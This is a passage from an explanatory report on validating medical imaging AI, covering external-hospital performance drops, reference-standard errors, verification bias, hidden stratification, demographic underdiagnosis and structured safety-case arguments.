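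This is good evidence about the cause, because the researchers controlled the prevalence. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Pooling the hospitals' data may not have been harmful in itself, as the pooled network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, though the intervals overlap widely.

The study also shows how low prevalence can hide a deterioration in the network. The researchers reset the cut-off for each test to give a sensitivity of about 95%. The Mount Sinai network then had a specificity of 43% and a positive predictive value of 48% at its own hospital. In Indiana, where 1% of X-rays showed pneumonia, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced the predictive value to about 1.7%. The actual value was 1.1%, which doesn't look much worse, but specificity had fallen to 9%, so the network flagged 91% of people without pneumonia instead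 of 57%.

Some of the gap in prevalence arose because the Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two datasets used. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports a similar problem in China. It compares results on a public dataset from Guangzhou with results from a hospital in Hainan, where doctors combine tests for the germ with X-rays and clinical signs. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was up to 0.19 lower in Hainan. The hospitals probably differed in other ways too, so Hainan's stricter diagnosis may explain only part of the drop.

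Testing at another hospital won't reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might then score well at every hospital whose archive contains treated patients, but miss the condition in untreated emergency patients, who most need the diagnosis. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes research on a different kind of shortcut. Networks could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and those that relied on demographic cues did worse in new settings.

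### How often performance falls

External validation means testing a network on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its development data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested 86 algorithms this way. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 algorithms (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and by at least 0.10 for 21.

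If the algorithms worked equally well everywhere, about half would look worse in the second test by chance, so 81% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The size of a typical fall is less certain. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the studies covered very different tasks and measures, that the external datasets were usually smaller, and that researchers may not have published all their results. They found no study characteristic associated with the size of the fall. A hospital therefore can't assume that an algorithm will perform as well there just because its developers used a large dataset or a particular design.

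More recent results are mixed. Suleman and colleagues looked for studies published between 2022 and mid-2025 and found a median fall in AUC of only about 0.03. But just six studies met their criteria, not all reported an AUC, and the review contains mistakes (its main table describes a study of the nasopharynx as one of prostate cancer). The worst result came from software that detects neck fractures. Its sensitivity was 85% in the internal test and 86% among older trauma patients, but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%. A hospital that checked only for missed fractures would not have noticed this drop.

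*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) found much larger falls in performance. It tested a network that classifies the edge of a breast mass, then uses that classification to predict cancer. The network's AUC for classifying edges was 0.95 on images from Duke University, where its developers had trained it, but 0.63 on images from Emory University and 0.70 on images from the company iCAD. The AUC for predicting cancer fell by an average of 0.12 across this network and two others, though the confidence intervals overlapped because the test sets were small.

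Shortcuts in the image background probably don't explain this network's drop in performance. Moffett and colleagues found that 94% of its strongest activation at Duke, 100% at Emory and 92% for iCAD lay within the area that radiologists had marked. The network still misclassified what was in that area, so a heat map that highlights the lesion is poor evidence that a network will work at a new hospital.

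Many developers hope that foundation models will reduce these losses. A foundation model is a large network that developers train on a huge collection of images, usually without diagnoses, and then adapt to a specific task. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that this pretraining often helps when the images change but the relationship between image and diagnosis does not, because the basic structures are still similar. That is a good reason to expect a smaller loss on a new scanner, but not to expect help when two hospitals diagnose the same image differently. Pretraining would not necessarily prevent a shortcut either, since a network trained on images from many hospitals may be even better at identifying which hospital an image came from. A retinal system built on a foundation model would therefore need the same tests on each scanner as any other retinal system.

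### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Networks that looked identical in testing can also perform differently at a new hospital. Many rules fit the same training images equally well, which researchers call underspecification, and chance events during training help determine which rule a network learns.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment on networks that detect diabetic retinopathy. The researchers trained several networks in the same way on photographs from four types of camera, then tested them on a fifth type. AUC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test set. Calibration (how well predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease) was nearly identical between networks on each of the four familiar cameras but differed noticeably on the fifth.

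A good result at a second hospital supports a safety claim only for the particular trained network that achieved it. If the developer retrains the network in the same way, the new version might match the old one on the original test data but miss twice as many patients on an unfamiliar camera. Developers can reduce this risk by testing several trained versions on a scanner they left out of training, choosing the one that performs best, and then testing it on new cases.

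Combining copies of a network, as the Moorfields system does, makes the result depend less on one training run, but it doesn't help when all the copies have the same weakness. The three networks in the breast study had similar AUCs for classifying edges at Duke (0.92 to 0.95), and their AUCs fell to similar levels elsewhere. Equal scores on one test set don't show whether networks will perform differently at the next hospital or all fail there.

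### Estimating performance without diagnoses

A new hospital can collect thousands of scans in a few months, but it may take years to learn the final diagnoses. Some methods therefore try to estimate performance from the unlabelled scans alone. Each has to assume that something stayed the same between the original test and the new hospital.

One method reweights the old test results to match the new hospital's mix of images. It assumes that the same image would mean the same diagnosis in both places, and that the old test included every kind of image the new hospital produces. It couldn't have predicted the 46.6% error rate on the Spectralis scanner, because the researchers had no similar-looking scans from the original machine to give more weight to.

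Another uses the old sensitivity and specificity to work out the new prevalence. For the invented network, the share of patients flagged is:

> share flagged = 0.98 × prevalence + 0.10 × (1 − prevalence)

If the network flags 11.8% of patients at a new clinic, the formula gives a prevalence of 2%, from which the clinic can calculate the predictive values. But if a different scanner has reduced specificity to 85%, the network will flag 16.7% of patients. Using the same formula, the clinic would mistake the extra false positives for disease and calculate a prevalence of 7.6% and a positive predictive value of about 45%, when the true values are 2% and 12%.

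The third method uses the network's own predicted probabilities. If the 812 unflagged patients in the original example have an average predicted risk of 0.25%, the clinic should expect about two missed cases among them. This works only if the probabilities are still calibrated, and evidence from medical imaging suggests they may not be. Zech and colleagues compared their networks' predicted probabilities with the actual frequency of pneumonia. The calibration slope, ideally 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, and both extremes occurred when they tested one hospital's network at another. An estimate based on those probabilities would have been badly wrong. The retinopathy networks' calibration also changed on the new camera, which is when a hospital would want to use this method.

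Unlabelled scans are more useful as a warning. When the Moorfields system was run on the Spectralis scans, its five copies disagreed so strongly that staff could have seen the problem without knowing any diagnoses. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* proposes a way to tell whether a detected shift is in prevalence, in the images or in both, which would help a hospital choose the right correction. The method doesn't estimate how many patients the network would miss. The absence of a warning also doesn't show that sensitivity is unchanged, because copies with the same weakness can agree on a wrong answer.

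### Several outside hospitals or every hospital

If unlabelled scans can't show whether results carry over, someone has to test the network on diagnosed patients, and people disagree about where. Some want developers to validate a network at several outside hospitals before making any general claim. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a systematic review, says that only separate test data representative of the target population can demonstrate performance. Zech and colleagues recommend data from a variety of hospitals. Others hold instead that a claim about a particular hospital needs a test at that hospital, because results from elsewhere can't show how the network will perform with the scanners and patients there.

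One reason to test at several sites is practical. A test needs 969 urgent patients to have a fair chance of verifying the 98% target for a network whose true sensitivity is 99%. If fifty hospitals each ran this test, they would need more than 48,000 urgent patients in total, and a small clinic might never find 969.

A local test can also share the weaknesses of the local data. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatients' portable X-rays from emergency patients' with 100% accuracy, partly because the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients. A network that used these differences between departments to predict pneumonia could pass a test at Mount Sinai and then get worse when the hospital bought new machines. Testing at a varied set of outside hospitals would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

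Supporters of local testing can reply that a good average across hospitals isn't a promise about the next one. Suppose a developer measures the sensitivity of one fixed version at five hospitals and gets 99.5%, 99.2%, 98.9%, 98.4% and 98.0%. The average is 98.8% and the standard deviation is 0.6 percentage points. If each hospital's figure is exact and hospitals vary roughly according to a normal distribution, the lower 95% bounds are:

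> Average over all such hospitals: 98.8 − 2.13 × 0.6 × √(1/5) ≈ 98.2%
>
> The next hospital: 98.8 − 2.13 × 0.6 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 97.4%

The results support the claim that average sensitivity is at least 98%, but not the claim that the next hospital will reach 98%. Even if the developer tested enough hospitals to know the average and the spread between hospitals exactly, the lower bound for the next hospital would be about 97.8%, because roughly one hospital in eleven would have a sensitivity below 98%.

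The local test can be smaller than the original study. A hospital could run the network on 50 of its own urgent patients and investigate if it missed more than three. A network with a sensitivity of 98% would pass about 98% of the time, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. But a network with a sensitivity of 95% would still pass about three times in four. The hospital would need about 500 consecutive patients to find 50 urgent ones, which would take less than three weeks at the example hospital, and it could use past patients whose diagnoses it already knows.

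It is probably best to require both full-sized tests at several varied hospitals before anyone sells the network widely and a small test at each hospital before that hospital relies on the results. The small test would catch a failure like the one on the second scanner, but it wouldn't verify the 98% target. A hospital that wanted to claim it meets that target for its own patients would have to keep counting cases after the small test.

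Whether the small test is enough depends on how much true sensitivity varies between hospitals. To measure this, researchers would have to test one fixed version of the network at perhaps 20 hospitals, using the same cut-off and reference standard at each. If the average were again 98.8% and the standard deviation between hospitals were below about half a percentage point, at least 95% of hospitals would meet the target, and full local tests would add little. If the spread were larger, researchers would then check whether anything known in advance, such as the scanner or the share of early disease, predicted which hospitals fell short. If so, developers could limit the claim to the kinds of hospital expected to meet the target. If not, as the review of 86 algorithms gives some reason to fear, each hospital would need its own full test.

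Such a study would have to be large. With 969 urgent patients at each hospital, the standard error of the network's sensitivity there would be about 0.35 percentage points, small enough to reveal a spread of half a point across 20 hospitals. With 50 patients at each, it would be about 1.5 points, and chance variation would hide the differences between hospitals. Indiana's 39 pneumonia X-rays and the 116 patients on the second scanner were enough to reveal large failures, but too few to show whether a network that does well at five hospitals will meet a 98% target at a sixth.

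## Errors in reference diagnoses and failures hidden by averages

Even a test on the right patients can produce a misleading score. If a reference diagnosis is wrong, testers may count a correct answer as a miss, or the reverse. Sensitivity is averaged over everyone who needs urgent referral, so a network can score well overall while missing most of these patients in a small group.

### How people make reference diagnoses

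The cheapest reference diagnosis is one clinician's reading of the image. Several clinicians can instead read it independently and settle disagreements by majority vote, by deferring to a senior colleague, or by discussing the image until they all agree (adjudication). A reference diagnosis can also use information from outside the image, either a pathologist's examination of biopsied tissue or follow-up showing what later happened to the patient. The Moorfields researchers used follow-up, taking final diagnoses from patients' records.

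Biopsy and follow-up are usually stronger evidence than a reading, but both can be wrong. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement on tissue samples had a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A disease that doctors find at follow-up a year later may not have been there on the day of the scan.

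*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared several of these methods. Three retina specialists and three other ophthalmologists graded 1,813 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. The retina specialists then adjudicated their disagreements and found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs.

| Who graded the photographs | Share of the 210 they recognised |
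|---|---|
| One retina specialist | 74–82% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88% |
| One ophthalmologist | 75–76% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 84% |

The retina specialists' most common mistake was to overlook microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. They seldom reported disease when the consensus found none, and their specificities were at least 97.5%. The comparison probably overstates the specialists' accuracy, since they helped to form the consensus, and nobody checked the consensus against anything else.

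A high overall agreement rate can hide this kind of disagreement. In *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, five specialists matched the final consensus on referable retinopathy in 96.5% of their gradings, but they recorded no disease in 45 of the 225 gradings with a consensus diagnosis of disease.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Suppose 3% of the patients labelled urgent in a test set don't need urgent referral. A perfect network wouldn't flag them, but testers would count each one as a miss, so the network would score 97% and fail the hospital's 98% target. Testing more patients wouldn't help. In the 969-case test from the earlier section, which allows 12 misses, testers would expect to count 29 misses, and the perfect network would have less than one chance in 1,000 of passing.

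An error rate of 3% is realistic. In Krause and colleagues' data, the retina specialists' majority vote graded 195 photographs as moderate or worse, and the consensus later moved ten of them (5%) to a milder grade. Much smaller error rates also matter when the target is so close to 100%. If all the labels are correct, a network with a true sensitivity of 99% has an 82% chance of passing the 969-case test. If 0.5% of the urgent labels are wrong, and the network correctly leaves those patients unflagged, its chance falls to about 31%.

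The score can also be too high. Suppose 1,000 patients need urgent referral, but readers overlook a faint sign in 30 of them and label them non-urgent. The network, trained on similar readers' labels, misses the same 30 patients and 15 others. Testers count 15 misses among 970 urgent patients and report a sensitivity of 98.5%, when the true figure is 95.5%. On the earlier estimates, four or five people a year would lose their sight, more than twice the hospital's limit. If a better network caught those 30 patients, its measured sensitivity would not rise, and testers would record 30 false alarms.

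A small experiment suggests that shared errors can also make a network look more helpful than it is. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect network. The network had learned from a public dataset's labels, and the researchers first scored the students against labels from the same dataset. By those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the network to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels and judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

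A student who accepted one of the network's mistakes was marked correct whenever the public label contained the same mistake. The panel found disease in five of the 25 X-rays labelled healthy, but judged none of the 25 labelled diseased to be healthy. However, the panel's members agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full grading scale, and 27 images is a small sample. The study is stronger evidence that the measured benefit depends on the reference standard than that the panel's standard was right.

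### Diagnoses confirmed only after a positive result

Some reference diagnoses are missing because doctors seldom order a biopsy or a specialist examination for someone whose test looks normal. If testers score only the patients with a confirmed diagnosis, they leave out most of the network's misses. Researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme.

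| Image result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the imaging test caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal image had a biopsy, so the five cancers found among them imply about 50 among all patients with normal images. The corrected estimate for patients with abnormal images is 67 cancers, so the test's sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The correction also raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

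This correction assumes that, among patients with the same image result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who didn't. If doctors chose people with worrying symptoms for biopsy, the correction would exaggerate the number of missed cancers. When the biopsies find few missed cancers, one more or fewer can also change the result substantially. With one cancer among the 40 biopsies instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would be 87% instead of 77%.

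The retinal clinic would have the same problem if specialists examined every flagged patient but only a sample of the others. The invented network leaves about 8,120 patients a year unflagged, 20 of whom need urgent referral. The table shows what could happen if a specialist reread 400 of these patients' scans, chosen at random.

| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
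| 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 94.1% |

The true sensitivity is 98% in every row, so an audit of this size can't settle whether the network meets the target.

Verification bias can also distort a comparison with clinicians. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, ran software on old mammograms. Women whom the software flagged but the radiologists had not recalled had no further tests at the time, so some correct flags may have counted as false alarms. The researchers partly addressed this by including cancers found at the next screening round or later.

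Restricting the test to patients who had a biopsy gives everyone a firm diagnosis but changes the mix of patients. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* reports that studies of thyroid nodules mostly include nodules that surgeons removed and leave out those that doctors only monitored, which are presumably more often harmless. According to the review, such studies likely overstate the performance of AI models.

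Using different reference standards for positive and negative results is another compromise. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that if patients with positive results get the better standard, testers will overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. The planned HERMES trial of the Moorfields system avoids this by having a reading centre supply the reference decision for patients whether or not they are referred (protocol: *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*). However, the centre's graders work from the scan and a clinical summary, so they could still miss what the system misses.

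### Keeping readers' disagreement in the score

A majority vote treats a patient whom two of three readers call urgent the same as one on whom all three agree. Lionetti and colleagues recommend "soft" metrics, which replace the yes-or-no label with a probability *p*, such as the share of readers who voted yes. In this form, sensitivity is:

> soft sensitivity = (sum of *p* over flagged patients) ÷ (sum of *p* over all patients)

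Suppose three readers all call 90 patients urgent, two of the three call another 10 urgent, and only one calls a further 20 urgent. A network flags all of the 90, eight of the 10 and none of the 20. Measured against the majority vote, its sensitivity is 98%. Its soft sensitivity, which weights each patient by the fraction of readers who called them urgent, is 95.3 ÷ 103.3, or about 92%. It is lower because it includes the 20 patients whom one reader called urgent, each of whom may be urgent.

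When Lionetti and colleagues rescored four networks on nine tasks with skin images and chest X-rays, the soft scores were usually lower, and a different network came first on several tasks. A hospital can't carry over its 98% target unchanged, though, because in the example a network that copied the majority vote perfectly would have a soft sensitivity of only 93.5%. The votes also don't measure errors that all the readers share. If every reader overlooks the same faint sign, *p* is zero and missing the sign doesn't lower the network's score.

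*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) instead estimates how often a network would agree with the next qualified reader. The data covered 1,144 possible cell nuclei on slides from five patients, with five readers. Observed agreement was about 55%, but the estimate ranged from 42% to 65% when Olayinka varied the statistical assumptions and the slides. A hospital could use such an estimate to predict how often its staff will dispute the network's output, but agreement isn't evidence that either side is correct.

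If readers split evenly on many cases, no scoring method can recover the correct diagnoses. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. The practical response is to get better diagnoses for disputed cases, from follow-up or further tests, or to report those cases separately instead of giving them a yes-or-no score.

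### Groups hidden in the average

Even if every reference diagnosis is correct, an average can hide a dangerous failure. One label often covers several clinically different kinds of case, and nobody can calculate the network's performance on each kind unless someone has labelled the kinds separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification.

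Their main example is the chest-tube shortcut from the previous section. They examined a network trained to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest tube (drain), and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
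|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than those with an untreated pneumothorax, which can kill.

The hidden group can also be a subtle form of the disease. A hip fracture network in the same study had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, a less common type. Judged only on its observed overall detection rate, the network would meet a 98% target, although radiologists need the most help with subtle fractures.

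### Differences by sex, ethnicity and insurance

Sometimes hospitals record a patient's group but testers don't report results by group. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports underdiagnosis rates for networks trained on three American datasets with a combined 707,626 chest X-rays. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a disease label whom a network labelled "no finding". In the dataset with the fullest records, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, public insurance for Americans with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

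The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms, so the networks weren't making more mistakes of every kind on them. One possible reason is that healthy X-rays are more common in some groups, particularly among the young, and a network may learn to predict "no finding" more readily for them. That could explain part of the gap, but illness in those groups would still be missed more often.

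The real gap could be larger than the measured one, because the reference diagnoses may also contain errors. Software extracted the labels from clinical reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that doctors themselves underdiagnose some of these groups. If a doctor missed a Black patient's disease, the label would be "no finding", and a network that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct.

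Newer networks haven't eliminated these differences. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a foundation model that learned from X-rays and their accompanying reports instead of separate disease labels. It detected three conditions in 666 X-rays about as well as radiologists, or better. But its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than those of three radiologists did on average.

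On a Spanish dataset, the model's miss rates for women and men differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The widest gap, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, with a published 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval looks far too narrow because there were only 102 cases. If half were women, chance alone would leave an uncertainty of at least ten points either way. Many of the smaller gaps could therefore be due to chance. Differences between age groups exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings and are harder to attribute to chance.

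### Looking for groups nobody labelled

In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends evidence that a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. Testers can provide such evidence only for characteristics in their records, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the information developers have. The chest X-ray dataset, for instance, had no label for whether a patient had a chest drain.

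Clinicians can list the important kinds of case before the test and label them, as a radiologist did for the hip fractures. A professional body could standardise the list, which would make products easier to compare. But such a list contains only the kinds people thought to include, it takes experts many hours, and a new treatment or disease can make it out of date.

In an error audit, a clinician looks through the network's missed cases and false alarms for anything they have in common, which is how the radiologist spotted the missing drains. This takes less work than labelling every kind of case, but the clinician has to recognise the pattern and may overlook a group with only two or three cases in the test. The clinician also won't see errors that the network shares with the reference standard, because those count as correct answers.

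Clustering software groups images that a network represents similarly, so that people can check the groups with the most errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group. The same method failed to separate the important kinds of case in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate version in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. A general-purpose image model summarised each image, and the software sorted the images into 15 groups using these summaries and the tested network's predictions. To check the method, the researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and trained a network that came to rely on them. The software recovered the resulting differences in accuracy without being given any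 information about either mark.

They then tried it on a network that detects enlarged hearts in unaltered X-rays. The network was around 90% accurate on most groups, but below 60% on some. Sorting the same patients by recorded characteristics such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. This is good evidence that standard subgroup reports can miss serious weaknesses, but it doesn't show what the patients in the worst groups had in common. The software also used the network's predictions to form the groups, so some groups may just be collections of borderline images.

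A low accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error caused it. In the researchers' skin cancer test, the worst group had an accuracy of 5%. It contained 721 harmless lesions and only 17 cancers, so nearly all of the roughly 700 errors must have been false alarms.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the summaries clustering relies on may omit the differences that cause errors, because developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation between images. Software that flags unusual images can also miss errors, because a slight change in how staff take the X-ray can reduce accuracy without making the image look unusual.

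Testers can also assemble a set of hard cases, such as untreated pneumothoraces or X-rays with an added hospital tag. With 50 untreated cases, they could measure a weakness that an ordinary test would hide. But someone has to suspect the weakness first, and artificial marks may not resemble real ones. The score on such a set is also not an estimate of performance in the clinic.

Testers need new cases to confirm a problem in a suspicious group, whichever method found it, because a high miss rate can arise by chance. Suppose software divides 750 diseased patients into 15 groups of 50, and the network's true miss rate is 10% in every group. The chance that at least one group will show a miss rate of 20% or more is still 31%.

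### Rewriting the claim

A developer can respond to these problems by adding clauses to the safety claim. The simplest clause sets a minimum performance for each important group, such as the 90% considered earlier for severely short-sighted patients. The invented retinal network would fail that clause, although it just meets the overall target.

A second kind of clause weights errors by severity. Suppose an invented network misses 10 of 200 pneumothoraces with a drain and 15 of 50 without one. Its overall sensitivity is 90%. If the hospital counts an untreated case as ten times as important as a treated one, the weighted miss rate is:

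> (10 × 1 + 15 × 10) ÷ (200 × 1 + 50 × 10) = 160 ÷ 700 ≈ 23%

Clinicians have to choose the weights, as they did for the Moorfields penalty points, and their choice changes the rate. With a weight of five, it would be about 19%.

The weights must also differ for misses and false alarms. Eye researchers often use a form of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of the number of grades between the two answers, regardless of direction. In Krause and colleagues' study, the network and one of the ophthalmologists both scored 0.84 on this measure, but the network detected 97% of moderate or worse disease and the ophthalmologist 75%. The network's large errors were nearly all overestimates of severity.

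A claim can also list findings that the network must never miss, such as an untreated pneumothorax, but no test can verify "never". The Moorfields system sent none of 252 urgent patients to "observation only", yet this result supports only a claim that it sends at most about 1.2% of such patients there. The list works better as a rule for what happens after a miss. For example, a single confirmed miss could require the manufacturer to investigate and the hospital to have a specialist read similar scans in the meantime.

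Critics of longer claims object that each added clause relies on fewer patients, which makes its estimate less certain. Verifying a high target separately in each small group can take years, as the earlier calculations showed. The number of groups multiplies when testers combine characteristics. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left groups of 15 or fewer patients out of their results because they couldn't study them reliably. A manufacturer might have to reject a good network because it failed one clause out of twenty by chance.

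An uncertain estimate for the right patients can be more useful than a precise one for the wrong mix of patients. In the pneumothorax example, the 95% interval for overall sensitivity runs from about 86% to 93%. The interval for untreated patients is much wider, from about 55% to 82%, but it lies entirely below the overall interval. A hospital that saw only the fairly precise average would have no warning that the network is more likely to miss a pneumothorax in untreated patients.

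The objection is stronger for small differences, since 50 cases are too few to reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 95% from one of 90%. Binding clauses are therefore better limited to groups, chosen before the test, in which a miss does serious harm or there is a specific reason to expect the network to do poorly. Developers can publish results for other groups with confidence intervals but no pass mark, so that a hospital with many such patients knows what to check.

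## What an argument about data and development adds to test results

A careful reader of the development records could have found the causes of some of the failures in the last two sections before anyone scored the network. About four fifths of the collapsed lungs in one X-ray collection already had a chest drain. The developers of the retinal system had at first trained it on scans from only one manufacturer. Testing on similar images doesn't reveal either problem, however many images there are. Safety researchers therefore want developers to submit a written argument about the data and development along with the test results. People disagree about whether such an argument can justify more confidence in a network than its scores do, or only makes the scores more persuasive.

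### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of linked symbols. A goal is a claim, such as "the network flags at least 98% of urgent patients". A strategy explains how narrower goals together support a broader one, and a solution points to evidence, such as a test report. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond marks a claim that still lacks full support.

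A black square, called an assurance claim point, shows that readers need a reason to trust the item beside it. That reason goes in a separate confidence argument. For example, the main argument might be that the network meets the target because it missed only 12 of 969 urgent patients. The confidence argument would then explain why those 969 patients resemble the ones the clinic will see. Without the square, readers could easily overlook a missing explanation.

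### The argument behind the retinal results

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning in Medical Diagnosis*, started from the argument implicit in the Moorfields study, that the test results show the system performs at least as well as clinical experts. Picardi and Habli drew a longer version in GSN, but every claim in it about referral decisions still rests only on the system's results on the test patients.

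They give more support to their claims about the segmentation network. For the clear parts of a scan, they cite its agreement with hand-drawn maps. For the unclear parts, they cite videos of the different maps that the network's copies produce. They put a diamond under the claim that clinicians can readily view the maps, to show that evidence is missing, because it was unclear how well clinical experts would accept the maps. Few readers of an ordinary results section would have noticed this gap.

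An argument that goes straight from results to claim leaves at least six gaps. For the retinal system, they are:

| Subject | What the test results leave open |
|---|---|
| Operating environment | Whether a result from the Moorfields referral pathway holds anywhere else |
| Benchmark | Whether the eight clinicians represent those who would otherwise make the decision |
| Model | Why the developers chose these networks, and what they changed during development |
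| Development data | Whether the training scans were accurate and relevant to the clinic |
| Test data | Whether the 997 test patients resemble future ones, and who selected them |
| Safety | Whether matching clinicians' accuracy keeps harm within a tolerable limit |

In the 2019 pattern, the top-level claim is about performance for a stated setting, benchmark and model, and the test results are the evidence for it. The pattern also requires confidence arguments for the operating environment, benchmark, model, development data and test data.

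A hospital could support the description of the operating environment by checking it against a few hundred recent referrals. The developers would have to defend the benchmark by explaining why eight Moorfields clinicians are a fair comparison for the staff of a smaller hospital. They could also keep a log of every version of the model they tried and why they changed it. Reviewers could then see whether the developers had picked the final version because it scored well on the test patients.

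These five confidence arguments would not show that the network is safe, because a developer could justify all five and still have a network that matches clinicians who miss too many urgent patients.

### Four requirements on the data

The confidence arguments about data need requirements to check the data against. In AMLAS, the York method that derives a network's requirements from hazards, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to write four kinds of data requirements before collecting any data. The examples in the table are illustrative.

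| Property | What the developers specify | Example for retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended setting | Every scan comes from an adult referred with suspected macular disease, on one of the two scanner models the clinic uses |
| Completeness | Which kinds of variation the data must cover | For each scanner model, the data include at least 50 urgent patients whose scans a cataract has dimmed |
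| Accuracy | How correct the labels must be | Specialists recheck 300 randomly chosen labels against follow-up records and find none wrong |
| Balance | How the cases must be distributed | Severely short-sighted people make up at least 15% of the urgent patients in the development data |

A reviewer can check each example by counting, which is an improvement on a promise to use "high-quality, representative data". But someone still has to justify the numbers. If specialists find no errors in 300 labels, the rule of three supports a claim that at most 1% are wrong. That may be good enough for training but not for testing a 98% target, because wrong labels on 0.5% of urgent patients can make a good network fail.

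The first retinal system would have failed the relevance requirement at any clinic with the second type of scanner. Developers can sometimes use data from elsewhere, but they have to explain why the differences don't matter. Hawkins and colleagues say that developers who use American hospital data in a British system, for example, should state how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries.

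Full completeness quickly becomes impossible. Hawkins and colleagues describe a road sign network with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Even a retinal clinic with two scanner models, three grades of image quality and five age bands has 30 combinations. The example hospital sees about 50 severely short-sighted urgent patients a year, an average of fewer than two per combination. The developers should list the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. They can fill some gaps with altered images, such as rotated copies of real X-rays, but 20 rotated copies of one patient's scan are still evidence about only one patient.

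On accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues cite the retinopathy grading study from the previous section. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the labels came from the retina specialists' adjudication instead of their majority vote.

The training data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure was unbalanced. Men made up 93.6% of the patients, although doctors would use the model for women too. For the retinal network, including more short-sighted patients in the development data may help it learn to read their scans, but testers still need either test data that matches the clinic's own mix of patients or separate results for each group.

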